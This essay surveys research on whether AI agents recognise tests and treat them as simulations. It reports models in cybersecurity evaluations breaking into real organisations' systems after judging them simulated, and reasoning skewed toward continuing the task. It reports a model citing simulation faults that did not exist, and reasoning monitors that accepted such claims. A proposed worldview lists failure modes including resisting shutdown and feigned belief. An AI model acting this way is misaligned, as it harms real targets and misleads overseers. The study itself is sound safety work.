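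Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, and a model's ability to pick out tests when asked as something closer to an upper bound. The gap between the two can be very large. Petri complicates measurement further because its auditor can return to an earlier point and try again when the agent becomes suspicious, much as Bostrom's simulators might rerun a world from a saved state. In the final attempt, the agent may have had no suspicion, or may have been suspicious without mentioning it. Souly and colleagues therefore report awareness separately for the last attempt, for any attempt, and averaged over all attempts.

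Even perfect detection of awareness wouldn't show how it affects behaviour, because the runs an agent recognises may differ from the rest in other ways. *Propensity Inference* (2026) mentions that its researchers considered fitting a statistical model to separate the effect of awareness from other influences. An experiment that changes only the agent's belief about its environment would be more informative, and the simplest way to change that belief is to tell the agent what kind of environment it is in.

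### Telling the agent

If an agent already knows that its world is simulated, the builder does not need to hide it. This suits training and tests of skill, which concern what the agent can do. It suits tests of conduct less well, because the results show how the agent behaves when it knows it is being tested.

That may or may not differ from how it behaves otherwise. In *HarvestBench* (2026), agents play a game in which sparing animals puts them at a disadvantage. When researchers added a line saying that this was an evaluation and that they were recording the agents' actions, Claude Sonnet 5 went from killing 19% of the animals to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change significantly. peralice found an even larger difference between two versions of one model, so a builder can't assume the effect will be the same size in another model.

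Telling the agent that its world is simulated is also dangerous if the statement is wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the machines online. Models found real organisations' systems, took them for part of the exercise and broke into them. Anthropic found three such incidents in 141,006 runs, and later a fourth.

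One of the models noticed that it might be on the real internet but then decided that it wasn't, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. Another model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

### Mistaking real work for a simulation

Anthropic at first described these incidents as arguably reasonable mistakes by models that had received false information. In a later assessment, it withdrew that view and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue the task. When researchers showed fresh copies of the most worrying model individual results it had seen, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, the model conceded more often that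 it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Bayes' rule assumes that the reasoner assesses each observation without regard to which answer would be convenient. These models seem to have failed at that, so more evidence did not help much. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), also from the UK AI Security Institute, reports similar behavior in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes justified forbidden actions by saying that its world was simulated. It occasionally pointed out real faults in the simulation, but at other times it described faults that researchers checked for and did not find. In some cases it attacked a target after saying that the target was probably real.

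A milder form of the mistake occurs in ordinary use. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes highly confident that real coding sessions were tests. When it compared real conversations, it judged those with harmful requests least realistic, followed by those with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. An agent with this bias is more likely to doubt that users are real when they are in trouble.

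Making tests more realistic could make this worse. If the builder removed every difference between simulated and real work, real work would look just like a simulation. The agent's credence would then depend only on how common simulations are, and nearly all its training tasks may be simulated. Anthropic makes the related point that its own exercises often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real.

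### Conduct that doesn't depend on the answer

A builder could instead train the agent to behave the same way whether or not it believes the world is real. *Claude's constitution*, published by Anthropic, describes this aim as behaviour that is "safe and beneficial across all circumstances". Such training would remove the bias in tests and protect people whom the agent mistook for fictional characters.

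Taken literally, the rule is too strict. Deleting a practice database is harmless, and an agent that refused would be useless for practice. A more workable rule is for the agent to ask what would happen if it were wrong. Suppose an agent faces the same decision in 1,000 separate tasks, and each time is correctly 99% sure that its target is simulated. If it always goes ahead, it will harm about ten real targets. That is far too many for attacks on a company's computers, though it might be acceptable for slightly rude emails.

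Builders can help an agent stay within bounds by stating which systems it may access. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly listed the systems that belonged to the exercise. An agent can follow such a list without deciding whether any of the systems are real.

There is some evidence that training helps. In one experiment, adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not covered. Separately, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the most serious incident. In this simulation, the original model, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their world was simulated, which was true this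 time. The result therefore can't show what they would do in a real system, or that their conduct no longer depends on what they believe.

Testing this kind of training has the same weakness as the tests it is supposed to replace, because showing that an agent behaves equally well when it thinks the world is real requires a situation that the agent takes as real. Monitoring is a useful second defence. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an agent's actions, catch such behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

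### What deception costs

Builders who disguise tests well also teach AI systems to doubt what people tell them. Suppose people say "this is real" in every real task and in 95% of simulated ones. The statement is then only 1.05 times as likely in a real task as in a simulated one, so a system that knows these rates should barely change its mind. If people said it in only 1% of simulated tasks, it would multiply the odds that the task is real by 100.

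This could matter when people need an AI system to believe them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses offering a system payment for evidence that its goals conflict with ours. A system that has been through many invented scenarios might reasonably suspect that the offer is another experiment and keep quiet. *The hidden cost of our lies to AI* adds that tests of behaviour become unreliable if systems learn to recognise them and fail on purpose, which would make honest disclosure both more valuable and harder to obtain.

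Redwood Research does not propose giving up deceptive tests. It would still allow scenarios that tempt a system to seize power, for example, because they are important for safety and differ enough from an honest negotiation. It suggests three policies to protect trust elsewhere:

- Companies would not deceive systems about deals, or put them in invented scenarios that closely resemble one.
- A company would choose a particular phrase, promise never to lie to a system when the phrase is present, and block outside users from entering it.
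- Companies would compensate systems that harmed their own interests by helping people, especially if they had been deceived.

The special phrase is attractive because it lets people be believed when they need to be, while leaving them free to run disguised tests the rest of the time. But it works only if AI systems believe that the company keeps its promise, and a single well-known lie could destroy that belief. The rule about deals is harder to apply because, as Redwood Research admits, "too similar" to a real deal is vague. Compensating an AI system requires knowing whether it wants anything and, if so, what.

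### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, suggests using an agent's suspicion to improve its behavior. He reasons that if AI systems behave better when they believe someone is watching, a system that believed it was always being watched would have no unobserved moment in which to misbehave. His proposal, Simulation Theology, is a worldview for AI systems in which our entire universe is a simulation. He has not yet trained any model on it.

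In this worldview, a being outside the universe runs it to train human minds, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds before using them in the real one. The being sees everything and will end the simulation if humanity stops producing useful experience, which would also end the AI. Coerced or uniform human lives would spoil the training, so the AI must protect human freedom and variety as well as survival. Habdank wants these beliefs to give the AI a purpose and a personal stake in humanity's future, with the being's oversight as a fallback safeguard.

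He expresses the deterrent as a simple comparison. A harmful plan is irrational for the AI if:

p × q × L > G

Here p is the AI's credence in the worldview, q is the probability that the plan would provoke the simulator, L is the value the AI places on the world continuing, and G is what it expects to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that q is 1%, L is 100,000 and G is 20. At a credence of 5% the left side is 50, so the AI should abandon the plan. At 1% it is 10, so the plan is worth carrying out. Habdank replies that the AI can't calculate q, because it doesn't know how much harm the simulator will tolerate, and should therefore do no harm at all. But an AI that can't calculate q could just as easily guess that q is tiny, since the world has continued despite a great deal of harm in human history.

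Nothing the AI could observe would support this simulator over one with different preferences, such as one who rewarded entertaining disasters. Habdank himself cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who may be simulated should care less about others. He says he chose the details because they would make an AI behave well, and he insists that developers tell the AI this, because otherwise the worldview would be a noble lie. An AI that knows this has little reason to give the story much credence, which weakens the deterrent proportionally.

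He lists nine ways the idea could fail. An AI might decide that suffering is good training for people, resist being shut down because it believes the simulation needs it, or appoint itself the simulator's enforcer. Someone could manipulate it with fake messages from the simulator. It could pretend to believe, or stop believing after hearing a good counterargument. The cybersecurity incidents suggest a further danger, that an AI might accept that the universe is simulated without accepting that its inhabitants matter. Models in those incidents used the belief that their surroundings were simulated as a reason to go ahead.

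Habdank proposes comparing nine versions of the same model. One would learn the full worldview. Others would learn only part of it, or an equally elaborate story with no bearing on conduct, or the same commitments as plain rules. Researchers would compare how each version behaves when it thinks someone is watching and when it thinks nobody is. If the plain rules worked as well as the worldview, he says, developers should use the rules. A first trial would need no training, since researchers could put each version's text in a model's instructions. He warns, though, that the model might just play along.
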